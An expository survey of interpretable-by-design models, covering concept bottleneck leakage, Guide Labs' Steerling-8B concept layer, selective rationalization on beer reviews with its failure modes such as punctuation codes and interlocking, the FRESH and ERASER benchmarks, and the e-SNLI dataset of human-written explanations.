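The original bird dataset labelled each photograph with 312 yes-or-no attributes, about 3.7 million judgements in all. Each judgement came from a single online worker who was not a bird expert, and workers disagreed about details such as whether a belly was red or reddish-brown. Koh and colleagues settled these disagreements by majority vote. If more than half of the crows in the data were labelled as having black wings, they gave every crow that label. They then dropped attributes found in fewer than ten species, which left 112.

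The vote removed noise but also made the labels describe the species rather than the bird in each photograph. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) calls such labels class-level, because all training photographs of a species share them. A young bird or a female with different plumage gets the typical bird's labels, even if the photograph contradicts them.

Labeling the findings on knee X-rays requires radiologists. Most of the labels came from one reader per X-ray, and the study that collected them had checked for most findings only in people who showed arthritis at some point. The researchers assumed that these findings were absent in everyone else. As a result, the labels could not separate the two mildest grades, and the researchers had to merge them. They also dropped eight of the eighteen available findings, which were too rare for the model to learn and had made its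 predicted grades less accurate.

Concept labels can also save money by reducing the amount of training data needed. On the knee X-rays, the sequential model matched the black box with only about a quarter of the data. Koh and colleagues point out that a doctor already reading an X-ray can add notes cheaply, while recruiting another patient may involve an invasive procedure.

Someone must also choose the concepts before training begins. Knee grading is a favourable case because radiologists use these same findings to assign the grade. Few tasks are defined by a set of findings in this way, and for the others nobody knows in advance whether the list includes enough concepts.

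### What happens when a concept is missing

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) built a small artificial task in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. Three hidden numbers determine each example, and the answer is yes if at least two of them are positive. The natural concepts are whether each number is positive. The researchers gave one bottleneck model only the concepts for the first two numbers.

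With two true concepts, a model can determine that the answer is yes if both are positive and no if both are negative. They disagree half the time, and the answer then depends on the missing third number. The model does no better than chance in those cases, so its overall accuracy cannot exceed 75%.

Mahinpei and colleagues measured a related quantity, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen yes-example a higher score than a randomly chosen no-example, with ties counting as half. A model that guesses gets 0.5, and a perfect model gets 1. On this task, the most a model can get from two yes-or-no concepts is 0.875, and a network trained on the true labels of those two concepts reached exactly that. The jointly trained bottleneck model, which had the same two concepts, reached 0.999.

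The extra accuracy came from information in the concept scores beyond the concepts they were named for, a problem known as leakage. Each of the model's two scores predicted the missing third concept, at about 0.75 on the same scale.

### How a score of 0.62 can name a species

Leakage is possible because a concept score is usually a number between 0 and 1, not a yes or no. Suppose a model has a single concept, red wings, and must tell apart two equally common species, A and B, that both have red wings. Every label for the concept is yes, so a model that used only the presence of red wings would be right half the time.

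Suppose that joint training ends with a g that gives species A a score of 0.60 and species B a score of 0.62. The function f subtracts 0.61 from the score, multiplies the result by 500 and turns that into a probability for species B. A score of 0.62 gives 5, which corresponds to 99.3%, and a score of 0.60 gives −5, which corresponds to 0.7%. Compare this with a model that gives both species 0.61:

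| | Both species score 0.61 | A scores 0.60, B scores 0.62 |
|---|---|---|
| Average concept loss | 0.4943 | 0.4944 |
| Average answer loss | 0.693 | 0.007 |
| Species correct | 50% | 100% |

The hidden code barely increases concept loss and removes nearly all of the answer loss, so training will favour it at any ordinary value of λ. Someone reading the scores sees only that the model rates both birds as probably having red wings, but the answer depends on a difference of 0.02 that has nothing to do with wings.

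Accurate corrections can also make the answer wrong. If an expert confirms that a bird of species A has red wings and raises its score from 0.60 to 1, f computes 195 and predicts species B with near certainty. Koh and colleagues saw a milder version of this in their knee experiments. When they set λ to 0.01 instead of 1, replacing the model's scores with the true labels slightly increased the error.

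Joint training encourages such codes, but leakage also occurs without it. Mahinpei and colleagues removed every four and five from a set of handwritten digit images, then trained g on two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five", so the correct label was always no. They then froze g and trained f to tell odd digits from even ones using the two scores. The concepts were useless for this task, so accuracy should have been 50%, but it was 69%. The scores differed slightly from image to image, and the differences followed the main way in which the images varied. Even concepts that the researchers defined at random leaked, and a longer list of them leaked more.

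A user may therefore draw the wrong conclusion from a concept that seems important. In the task with three hidden numbers, the trained model gave the first concept more importance than it has in the true rule. Mahinpei and colleagues warn that a model could rely heavily on its score for "increased tremors" when diagnosing Parkinson's disease, even if tremors and the disease were not strongly related in the data.

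*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) proposes a way to measure leakage. It compares how much the learned scores and the human labels each reveal about the answer. If the scores reveal more, the extra information has leaked from the task. The same comparison between pairs of concepts shows whether one concept's score contains information about another. The check requires true concept labels, which are the expensive part of the method.

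### Remedies and what they give up

The simplest remedy is to round every score to yes or no before passing it to f. Researchers call the rounded concepts hard and the unrounded ones soft. In the example with red wings, both birds' scores round to yes and accuracy drops back to 50%, as it should with a useless list. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports the same effect on artificial data whose concepts carried no information about the answer. Accuracy was high with soft concepts and fell to near 50% with hard ones.

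Rounding also discards legitimate information, since a 51% probability of a bone spur and a 99% probability both become "yes". *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* recovers some of this information by averaging over several sets of yes-or-no predictions, which improved accuracy on tasks where uncertainty about a concept matters.

Sources disagree about whether hard concepts can leak information. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* holds that they cannot, by definition, provided that g learns the concepts without influence from the task. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts captured more about the digit images than they had expected. Ten such concepts can distinguish up to 1,024 kinds of image, so a long enough list can identify the answer even when no single concept is relevant to it.

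Another approach is to add an unnamed channel for information that the list of concepts omits. Mahinpei and colleagues tried this by adding a third, unlabelled unit to the model that lacked a concept. The unit did not reliably learn the missing concept, and sometimes it picked up information about the two named ones. Koh and colleagues point out that a channel that bypasses the concepts may also carry a property that a named concept represents, in which case a person who corrects that concept no longer controls the property's effect on the answer.

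A third remedy is to have a language model write the list. *Coreset Selection via LLM-based Concept Bottlenecks* (2025) describes how this usually works for images. The language model proposes concepts for the task, and a second model such as CLIP, which converts pictures and phrases into comparable lists of numbers, scores how well each picture matches each phrase. This removes most of the human labelling, so long lists take little effort. But the match scores are soft, which leaves room for leakage, and the labels may be wrong. Li and Huai (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models*, criticise earlier methods for ignoring this uncertainty, and propose estimating how reliable each machine-made label is and accounting for that in training.

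Mahinpei and colleagues suggest using leakage as a diagnostic. If soft scores predict the answer much better than hard ones, the concept list is probably missing something, and experts can split or replace concepts until the gap closes. This improves the explanation but requires the expert time that the other remedies try to save. Researchers do not all agree that leakage is always bad, as the title of *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) indicates.

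### Concept layers in language models

A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens and writes about every subject, so a list of 112 attributes would be far too short. Early text versions of the bottleneck only classified documents, and one of them used GPT-4 to label the concepts in each text. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) puts a layer inside the language model and trains each unit in it on one readable concept. The method covers text generation as well as classification, and its classifiers scale to datasets of more than 500,000 texts without using GPT-4 to label concepts.

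The start-up Guide Labs has tried the idea at a much larger scale. It announced a model with 8 billion weights in February 2026 (*Steerling-8B*) and published a technical report in June (*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*). Steerling is a diffusion model, which learns to fill in hidden tokens instead of always predicting the next one.

To build a list of concepts, the company had a language model attach about 500 million descriptive tags to 44 million short passages. Software grouped similar tags, and a language model named the groups. After merging duplicates and adding labels for things like tone, the team had 33,732 concepts. A smaller model then labelled about 11 billion passages. Humans checked only a tiny part of this work. Eight annotators rated names for 34 concepts, giving the machine-written names an average of 3.98 out of 5, against 3.50 for names written by other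 people. A language-model judge rated the relevance of the smaller model's labels at 2.94 out of 5 on average, on passages that model had not seen in training.

Just before Steerling chooses a token, its concept layer rewrites the model's internal state as a sum:

state = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

There are about three times as many unnamed concepts as named ones. The last step of the model is linear, so the score of every possible token splits exactly into a contribution from each concept and one from the remainder. This does not guarantee that the names are right. Guide Labs gives the example of a concept called "sports" that also holds information about gender, so its name would mislead the reader even though its contribution to the output would be correct.

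To limit such leakage, the training program often replaced the model's own concept scores with the labels, as independent training does. It always did this at first, and did it about half the time by the end of the main run. Another loss term penalised overlap between the named and unnamed concepts. Overlap still rose sharply in the last third of the run, and the company changed the loss for a follow-up phase, in which the model gradually shifted to relying entirely on its own scores.

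Guide Labs reports that concepts account for 87.6% of the model's output scores, and the remainder supplies the rest. That figure includes unnamed concepts, so it does not give the share from concepts whose meanings were known in advance. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes some of what the unnamed concepts had learned, including British spelling, typing errors and the word "you" in six languages. People worked out these meanings after training, so this part of the explanation is post-hoc. Guide Labs also tested smaller models with no remainder, which forces everything through the concepts, but kept the remainder because ability dropped too much without it.

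Guide Labs says Steerling comes within about 10% of the average score on standard benchmarks for open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computation. This comparison mixes the effect of the concept layer with differences in data and training methods. The company also trained small models with and without the layer on the same data, and found that the layer reduced performance only slightly, by an amount that did not grow with model size. Much of the layer's size depends on the length of the concept list rather than the size of the model, so the layer makes up about 89% of a model with 10 million weights but 4% of Steerling. But the evidence for large models is indirect, because Steerling used roughly 250 times as much computation as the largest of these test runs.

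Steerling needs far less compute than OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers because only its final step is readable. Guide Labs says it does not claim that people can understand the whole model.

Guide Labs also tested whether its concepts could control the model, the equivalent of correcting a bone spur. After the main training run, researchers picked 72 concepts at random and pushed the model's internal state towards each one as it wrote. A language-model judge scored the text from 0 to 2 for how strongly the concept appeared and from 0 to 2 for fluency. Pushing scored 1.07 for the concept and 0.97 for fluency, while describing the concept in the prompt scored 0.91 and 1.59. Some less common concepts never became active, however strong the push. The company attributes the lower fluency and the inactive concepts to the main training run, which had not included such edits, and it added them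 to the follow-up phase. This required a new dataset of about 400 million tokens with concept labels on individual tokens, because the original labels covered only whole passages.

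## Selected words as reasons: the beer-review experiments

A person can often justify a judgement about a text by pointing to a few of its words, and a system could do the same without a list of concepts. Researchers call the selected words a rationale. In *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) built a system that bases its answer on a rationale alone, and trained it without examples of good rationales.

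The data came from BeerAdvocate, a website where users describe a beer in about 145 words on average and give it separate star ratings for look, smell, palate and taste. One reviewer who described "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color" gave the beer five stars for look.

The system consists of two neural networks. The first, the selector, processes the whole review and gives each word a probability of being selected. The program then randomly keeps or drops each word according to these probabilities. The second network, the predictor, estimates the rating from only the selected words, called the rationale. A user who sees the rationale therefore sees all the text the predictor used.

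### The objective

Lei and colleagues trained both networks to minimise one cost:

cost = (predicted rating − true rating)² + λ₁ × selected words + λ₂ × switches

Ratings run from 0 to 1, and a switch is any point where a selected word is next to an unselected one. The first penalty keeps the rationale short, and the second favours whole phrases over scattered words.

The researchers set λ₁ between 0.0002 and 0.0004, and λ₂ at twice that. With λ₁ = 0.0003, the penalty for selecting all 145 words of a review is 0.0435, about five times the average squared error of their best full-text network (0.0087). The penalty for a six-word phrase in the middle of a review is 0.0030, since it has six words and two switches between selected and unselected text. Six isolated words have twelve switches and a penalty of 0.0090. Adding a word to an existing phrase lowers the total loss only if it reduces the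 squared error by more than 0.0003.

The star ratings are the only labels in this objective. In place of labels for the explanations, it uses a rule about their form and a requirement that each explanation be enough to produce the answer.

### Training through a yes-or-no choice

Training the predictor is routine because a small change to its weights produces a small change in the loss. The selector is harder to train because its choices are all-or-nothing. A small change to its weights might raise the probability of selecting "pleasant" from 0.50 to 0.51, but the word is still either in or out, so the loss usually stays the same and ordinary training has no slope to follow. The program also can't try every selection, since a 145-word review has about 4 × 10⁴³ of them.

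Lei and colleagues used a method in the style of REINFORCE, an algorithm from reinforcement learning. The program draws a few selections at random, runs the predictor on each and computes the cost. It then estimates the slope for the selector's weights as:

slope ≈ average of (cost × slope of the log-probability of the selection drawn)

Suppose that the probability of selecting "pleasant" is 0.5, and that the cost is 0.02 with the word and 0.05 without it. The true slope of the average cost with respect to this probability is −0.03, so training should raise the probability. But each draw gives only a rough estimate of the slope. If the draw includes the word, the estimate is 0.02 × 2 = 0.04, which lowers the probability of a useful word. If the draw leaves it out, the estimate is 0.05 × (−2) = −0.10. The two average to −0.03, so the method is correct on average, but half of the draws move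 the probability in the wrong direction. In a full review, all 145 choices also share one cost, so it is hard to tell which word was responsible.

This noise makes results vary between training runs. Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, trained their own version of the system five times on sentences from film reviews, changing only the random seed. The scores ranged from 0.47 to 0.84, where 1 is perfect. They also tried 20 combinations of λ₁ and λ₂ for each dataset, and in many of these runs the selector chose the whole document or nothing. A different target length for the rationale required a new search.

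Later methods make the choice smooth. Gumbel-softmax computes a weight between 0 and 1 for each word from the selector's output and a random number drawn independently of the selector. With the random number fixed, a small change in the selector changes the weight a little, so a slope exists. But a word with a weight of 0.02 still passes a little information to the predictor, much as information leaks through soft concept scores. The straight-through method addresses this by rounding the weights to 0 or 1 when making predictions, but it computes slopes from the unrounded weights, which makes the slopes slightly wrong on average.

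Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, avoided that mismatch. Their method draws a number between 0 and 1, stretches it to the range −0.1 to 1.1, and clips the result to between 0 and 1. Any draw below about 0.083 becomes exactly 0, and any above about 0.917 becomes exactly 1. The method can therefore exclude words completely while keeping a slope for values in between. It also lets developers specify how much text to select, instead of searching for a λ that produces that amount. *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (2020) describes a closely related distribution built from the Gumbel-softmax.

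About 1,000 of the beer reviews had human labels showing which aspect each sentence described. The table gives the percentage of selected words that came from a sentence about the right aspect. All methods selected about 13% of the words for look and 7% for the other two.

| Method | Look | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words with the highest attention | 80.6 | 88.4 | 65.3 |
| Lei and colleagues | 96.3 | 95.1 | 80.2 |
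| Bastings and colleagues | 98.1 | 96.8 | 89.8 |

Both selectors did much better than attention, but the test is lenient because any word from the right sentence counts as correct, even "the" or a comma.

### A code made of punctuation

In *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019) pointed out that the two networks can succeed even when the rationale explains nothing. They divided the ratings into positive and negative, and described a selector that picks a full stop from every positive review and a comma from every negative one.

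Suppose a negative review compares a beer to swamp water. The selector processes the whole text, so it can detect that the review is negative, and it selects one comma. The predictor learned in training to associate commas with negative reviews, so it outputs "negative". The answer is correct and the rationale is as short as possible.

With λ₁ = 0.0003, selecting the comma adds a penalty of 0.0015 (one word and two switches), half the penalty for a six-word phrase. The penalty meant to make explanations readable therefore favours the code over the phrase, as long as both predict equally well. The guarantee about unselected words still holds because the predictor used only the comma, but the selector, which is a black box, now makes the decision.

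The punctuation code is an illustration, but *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* also reports a likely case from practice. The researchers trained the 2016 method on passages about how beers look, and it tended to select colour words such as "yellow" or "dark-brown". Most passages begin with the colour, so a selector could use some colours to mean positive and others negative. Accuracy was 76.4%, compared with 82.3% for a model with the full text. The researchers infer the code from the word choice and the drop in accuracy, though colour might also be a weak but genuine clue to the rating.

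They expected codes to be rarer when the system predicts a fractional rating, as in the 2016 experiments, because such ratings give the selector finer feedback than two classes do.

Their remedy was a third network, which receives only the unselected words and learns to predict the same label. The selector's cost then includes an extra term:

max(predictor's loss − third network's loss + h, 0)

The term is zero only when the third network does worse than the predictor by at least the margin h. A selector that picks out a comma leaves "swamp water" in the remaining text, so the third network predicts the label easily and the loss rises. To avoid the penalty, the selector has to move the informative words into the rationale. The researchers proved that a selection has the lowest possible loss if it meets their three conditions (enough information in the rationale, too little outside it, and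 a short and connected form), but the proof does not guarantee that training will find such a selection.

They also tested a selector that first classifies the full review and then receives the predicted label as an extra input, which makes a code easier to learn. The table shows the results for systems that selected 10% of the words in full beer reviews.

| Model | Correct predictions | Selected words from the right sentences |
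|---|---|---|
| 2016 method | 82.05% | 86.14% |
| 2016 method with third network | 83.45% | 86.54% |
| Selector with predicted label | 87.10% | 68.37% |
| Selector with predicted label and third network | 86.16% | 85.67% |
| Full text | 87.59% | – |

The selector with the predicted label almost matched the full-text model in accuracy, but its rationales were much worse. Adding the third network lowered accuracy by about one point and restored the quality of the rationales. For the 2016 method, the third network made little difference at this length, but when the systems selected 20% of the words, it increased the rationales' coverage of the relevant text from 80% to 85%.

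In a further test, the researchers masked the rationale in each review and asked two people to guess whether the review was positive. The guesses were right 63.5% of the time when the 2016 method had selected the rationales, and 58.0% when the full three-network system had. Masking a perfect rationale would reduce accuracy to 50%, the level of chance, so both systems had missed some useful words.

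### Interlocking

A system can also get stuck on poor rationales without any code. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization*, explain how with a text of two sentences, of which the selector must pick one. The first sentence is the better guide to the answer. Their example gives the loss for each combination of selector and predictor:

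| | Predictor adapted to sentence 1 | Predictor adapted to sentence 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Selector picks sentence 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Selector picks sentence 2 | 20 | 2 |

Suppose the selector starts with poor weights and picks sentence 2 every time. The predictor trains only on sentence 2, and the loss falls to 2. If the selector switches to sentence 1, the loss jumps to 10 because the predictor has never trained on that sentence, so training pushes the selector back to sentence 2. Adapting the predictor to sentence 1 while the selector still picks sentence 2 would raise the loss to 20. Both networks would have to change together to reach the best combination, which has a loss of 1.

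We can see from the same numbers why gradual training does not help. Let p be the probability that the selector picks sentence 1. A predictor adapted to sentence 1 has an average loss of 20 − 19p, and one adapted to sentence 2 has an average loss of 2 + 8p. The lower of the two losses is 2 at p = 0, rises to about 7.3 at p = 2/3, and falls to 1 at p = 1. Training that starts near p = 0 and reduces the loss in small steps therefore returns to p = 0.

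A real predictor could learn something about both sentences, which would lower the hill. But Yu and colleagues prove that, with the best possible predictor for each set of selection probabilities, the loss is always concave in those probabilities. A concave curve never has a valley in the middle, and it can have a low point at either end. This makes an early mistake hard to undo, and reducing noise in the slopes does not change the curve's shape.

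Interlocking affects accuracy as well as the explanation, whereas a good code can leave accuracy intact. Yu and colleagues' remedy, A2R, adds a second predictor during training. It receives the whole text, with each word or sentence weighted by its probability of selection, so it learns something about sentence 1 even while the selector favours sentence 2. An extra loss term keeps the two predictors' answers close, so that what one learns can guide the selector they share. After training, the developers discard the second predictor, and the answer again depends only on the selected text. The researchers report less interlocking and better agreement with human judgements on two artificial and two real datasets.

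### FRESH: training the parts separately

Jain and colleagues removed the joint training altogether. Their method, FRESH, has three steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the full texts.
2. Score every word by how important it seems to that classifier, using its attention or the slope of its output with respect to the word, and keep the top 10% to 30%.
3. Train a new classifier on the selected words only.

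No gradient has to pass through the selection, and the second classifier never influences the first, so neither interlocking nor a jointly learned code can develop. The scores in the second step do not need to represent the first classifier accurately, because the final answer comes from the second classifier, which receives only the rationale.

Jain and colleagues compared the methods on five datasets. They built all the systems on pretrained BERT-type language models and fixed the rationale length for each dataset. The scores are macro F1, an average of a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. The table gives the better of two variants for each earlier method and the best of four for FRESH, which may slightly favor FRESH.

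| Task | Text kept | Full text | 2016 method | Bastings and colleagues' method | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film-review sentences | 20% | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Topic of news articles | 20% | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| Results of medical trials | 10% | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Sentiment of full film reviews | 30% | 0.95 | 0.87 | – | 0.94 |
| Questions about a passage | 20% | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.67 |

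FRESH came within one to five points of the full-text model on four tasks. The gap was nine points on single sentences, where 20% of the text is only about three words. FRESH's results also varied much less between runs.

The comparison may be unfair to the earlier methods, because Jain and colleagues trained only the top two layers of each language model. They suspect this hurts methods that set word representations to zero. Bastings and colleagues tested their method on the same sentences, with five sentiment classes and an older type of network. It reached 45.8% accuracy using about 40% of the text, compared with 42.2% for the 2016 method and 47.4% for the full text.

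Selecting words has occasionally improved results. Lei and colleagues also tested their system on finding similar questions in a technical forum, where posts often contain irrelevant detail. On a 100-point scale of ranking quality, one version scored 55.6 using a third of the words in each post, compared with 53.0 for the whole post. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* reports the opposite for the 2016 method on the same forum, with 43.6 for a 20% selection and 51.6 for the whole post. The later experiment framed the task differently and left out preliminary training on question titles, so the earlier gain does not hold reliably across setups.

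People also tried to answer from the rationales alone. For full film reviews, they were right 92% of the time with FRESH's phrases and 99% with phrases that people had marked. They were right 84% of the time with a random stretch of the same length, which shows how easy the task is. For questions about a passage, they were right 69% of the time with FRESH's phrases, 65% with random stretches and 87% with human-marked text. The classifier did almost as well on the selected text as on the full passage, but that text helped people little more than a random stretch did.

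Jain and colleagues acknowledge that FRESH cannot show why it selected particular words or how the final classifier gets from those words to its answer.

### What ERASER measured

Comparisons like these were difficult because each group used its own datasets and measures. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, assembled seven datasets in which people had marked the words or sentences that supported each answer. The tasks included checking claims against source texts, answering common-sense questions and judging film reviews. The benchmark scores the prediction, the overlap between the system's rationale and the human one, and two quantities related to faithfulness:

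comprehensiveness = probability with the full text − probability without the rationale

sufficiency = probability with the full text − probability with the rationale alone

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency both measure how far the probability of the model's original answer falls. If that probability is 0.90 on the full text, 0.30 without the rationale, and 0.85 with only the rationale, comprehensiveness is 0.60 and sufficiency is 0.05. A good rationale has high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency. The model is not retrained on texts with gaps, so some of a drop may occur because such texts are unfamiliar to it.

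DeYoung and colleagues applied these two measures to models that score every word but still use the whole text. For fact-checking, attention had a comprehensiveness of 0.037, little better than the 0.034 for random scores. LIME, which fits a simple model around one input, scored 0.212. On film reviews, attention agreed better with the human rationales than LIME did (0.417 against 0.280), but its comprehensiveness was lower (0.129 against 0.187). Choosing between them by agreement with humans would therefore have favored the less faithful method.

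For systems that pass only selected words to a predictor, the researchers reported how well those words agreed with human rationales. They treated faithfulness as guaranteed, provided that the network that selects the words and the predictor are independent. They trained the 2016 method with and without human rationales as extra labels. The table gives the prediction score, then the overlap with human rationales on a scale from 0 to 1.

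| Task | Prediction, with human rationales | Prediction, answers only | Overlap, with human rationales | Overlap, answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking claims | 0.719 | 0.718 | 0.234 | 0.000 |
| Questions about a passage | 0.655 | 0.648 | 0.456 | 0.000 |
| Common-sense questions | 0.477 | 0.476 | 0.331 | 0.000 |

Predictions were almost identical, although one set of rationales had no overlap with the human ones. The researchers note that training on answers alone had degenerated for the last two tasks, which someone looking only at the prediction scores would not have noticed. The human rationales are also an imperfect standard, since annotators agreed substantially but not completely.

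### Work since 2025

Replacing the older networks with larger pretrained ones has not solved these problems. *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025) cites recent experiments in which pretrained models produced poor rationales, and proposes a framework for these models. It also surveys earlier remedies, including both the third network and A2R, as well as a design in which the selector and predictor share some of their weights.

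*Breaking Free from MMI* (2025) reconsiders the standard objective, which it describes as maximising mutual information, or how much the selected words reveal about the label. A punctuation code can do this as well as a genuine phrase, since a comma that appears only with negative labels reveals the label completely. The paper proposes finding rationales by probing which parts of the input a network uses.

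Other work keeps the two-part design and improves the training. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) trains transformers with gradients that pass through the whole system. *Learn from A Rationalist* (2026) combines straight-through Gumbel-softmax with knowledge distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another. The paper's basic objective is still close to the 2016 one, with one loss for predicting the label from the selected words and another for keeping the selection near a target length.

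## e-SNLI: learning from explanations that people wrote

Highlighted words can justify a beer rating because the evidence is already in the review. They work less well when the reason depends on a fact that the text leaves out. Suppose one sentence is "A man is inspecting a uniform" and another is "The man is sleeping." The two conflict because nobody can inspect a uniform while asleep, but neither sentence contains that fact. A system has to write out the reason to explain the conflict, and the obvious way to teach it to do so is to show it reasons that people have written.

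In 2018 Oana-Maria Camburu, then a doctoral student at Oxford, and three colleagues released e-SNLI, a large collection of explanations that people wrote. Her thesis, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Camburu, 2020), describes how she collected them and what models learned from them.

### Half a million written reasons

e-SNLI builds on the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, or SNLI. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) made SNLI with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, as they describe in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*. Each worker saw the caption of a photograph, without the photograph, and wrote three new captions: one definitely true (labeled entailment), one possibly true (neutral) and one definitely false (contradiction). The original caption is called the premise, and each new caption is a hypothesis.

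Each request specified the label in advance, so labeling took no work beyond writing the sentences. About 2,500 workers produced 570,152 pairs. Four more people each chose a label for roughly a tenth of the pairs. At least three of the five labels agreed for 98% of these pairs, and all five agreed for 58%.

Adding explanations to SNLI meant annotating the whole corpus again, which took 6,325 workers. They wrote one explanation for each training pair and three for each pair in the validation and test sets. *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith, 2020) reports that the average explanation is about 12 tokens long. The average SNLI hypothesis has about eight, so explaining a label usually took more writing than the hypothesis did.

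Quality was also harder to control. A program can check a label by counting the votes of five people, but it can't check whether a sentence is a good reason. Camburu therefore built checks into the web page where people worked. Workers first highlighted the words that mattered, then wrote a sentence that used at least half of them, plus other words to connect them. The page rejected explanations that copied the premise or the hypothesis. For neutral pairs, workers could highlight words only in the hypothesis, because they tended to explain what it left out of the premise instead of what it added.

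A program then searched for empty formulas such as "Just because [premise] doesn't mean [hypothesis]", which fits any neutral pair. It flagged 11% of the explanations, and workers rewrote those. Camburu graded 1,000 explanations and found an error rate of 9.6% overall and 19.5% for entailment pairs, partly because workers had an incentive to be brief and often gave one argument where the pair needed several. Some explanations still repeated the whole premise or hypothesis. *NILE* (2020) dropped every training example with such an explanation, which left about 532,000 of roughly 549,000.

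The explanations also don't fully carry over to a new version of the task. *e-SNLI-VE* (2020) replaced the captions with the photographs they described. It needed 11,335 new explanations from 2,060 workers for the validation and test sets, and it left the neutral pairs in the training set uncorrected.

### Predict then explain

Camburu started with a recurrent network, a type of model that processes text one word at a time and that transformers have since replaced. The network turned the premise and the hypothesis into a list of numbers, and a small classifier turned that list into a label. Trained on labels alone, the model labeled 84.01% of test pairs correctly.

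Her predict-then-explain model adds a decoder, which writes an explanation word by word from the same list of numbers and the predicted label. Training uses the combined objective:

total loss = α × label loss + (1 − α) × explanation loss

The explanation loss adds up the errors over every word, so it is much larger than the label loss, and α has to balance the two. Camburu tried nine values and kept 0.6, which gave the best label accuracy. The model labelled 83.96% of pairs correctly, so adding explanations barely reduced its accuracy.

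The model's explanations were mostly wrong. It labelled 80 of the first 100 test pairs correctly, and Camburu graded its explanations for those 80, giving partial credit for incomplete ones. The explanations scored 34.68%, so the model gave both a correct label and a correct explanation for only about 28 of the 100 pairs.

An automatic score would have missed this, because it rated the model's explanations about as high as human ones. The model's explanations scored 22.40 on BLEU, a standard measure of how many word sequences a text shares with reference texts. Camburu also scored one human explanation against the other two for the same pair, and the result was 22.51. *Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations* (2023) also calls automatic scoring on e-SNLI unreliable, and notes that researchers usually compare 50 to 100 explanations by hand. Anyone who trains a model on human-written explanations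 therefore also needs people to judge the explanations it produces.

### Explain then predict

Camburu's other design reverses the order. One network writes an explanation from the two sentences, without being given the label, and a separate network predicts the label from the explanation alone. When given human explanations, the second network predicts the correct label 96.83% of the time.

| Design | Correct labels | Score of explanations |
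|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 84.01% | – |
| Predict then explain | 83.96% | 34.68% |
| Explain then predict | 81.59% | 49.80% |
| Explain then predict, with attention | 81.71% | 64.27% |

One person graded the explanations, and the scores cover only the pairs among the first 100 that the model labeled correctly. The rows also differ in more than whether the label or the explanation comes first. Camburu chose the settings of the predict-then-explain model by label accuracy and those of the other two by how well they predicted the words of human explanations. Only the last model had attention, which let it focus on particular words of the premise and hypothesis as it wrote. She credits both of these differences for the better explanations.

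The loss of about two points in accuracy follows from the structure. In explain then predict, the label depends only on the explanation, so any mistake in the explanation can produce a wrong answer. In predict then explain, the label is final before the decoder starts, so a bad explanation can't change it. But the explanation also plays no part in the decision, and the decoder has no access to the classifier's workings.

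Cheah and colleagues say an explanation has causal faithfulness if the answer depends on it, and explanatory faithfulness if it reflects how the model decided. Explain then predict guarantees causal faithfulness because it predicts the answer from the explanation. Its explanatory faithfulness depends on the network that writes the explanation, and that network is a black box.

There are two reasons for doubt. First, Wiegreffe and colleagues point out that a network can't generate an explanation for a label without already having chosen one, at least implicitly. The decision may therefore happen before the first word of the explanation, where no one can see it. Second, the wording of an explanation can reveal the label. Workers often explained contradictions with "cannot X and Y at the same time" and neutral pairs with "just because X doesn't mean Y". The label-predicting network can rely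 on such phrases and ignore the reasoning. The scores in the table are consistent with this. Even with attention, the explanations behind correct labels earned only 64% of the marks, so the network often reached the right label from a faulty or incomplete explanation.

### Reasons that leave out the question

Wiegreffe and colleagues repeated the comparison with a 220-million-weight version of T5, a pretrained transformer. They also added CoS-E, a dataset with two editions that pairs multiple-choice questions about everyday life with human-written reasons. Their joint model writes the label and then the explanation, so it follows the predict-then-explain order. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

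| Dataset | Training examples | Answers only | Predict then explain | Explain then predict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | about 549,000 | 90.95 | 90.81 | 89.11 |
| CoS-E, first edition | 7,610 | 69.16 | 64.84 | 53.47 |
| CoS-E, second edition | 9,741 | 61.75 | 55.61 | 45.45 |

On e-SNLI, explaining lowered accuracy by about as much as in 2018, though accuracy without explanations was now much higher. On CoS-E, explaining before answering lowered accuracy by about 16 points, and even explaining afterwards lowered it by four to six.

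The small amount of data is probably part of the cause, but the reasons also leave out information given in the question. One question asks what people are trying to do when they eat a hamburger with friends, and the options are "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion". The human reason is "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time." That helps someone who has read the question, but the answering network in explain then predict sees only the reason and the three options. When Wiegreffe and colleagues gave such a network the human reasons, its accuracy on the first edition was 84.84%, and it rose to 90.42% when the network could also see the question. On e-SNLI, where Camburu had asked her workers for reasons that made sense on their own, such as "Anyone can knit, not just women," the same change added only about one point, from 97.67% to 98.72%.

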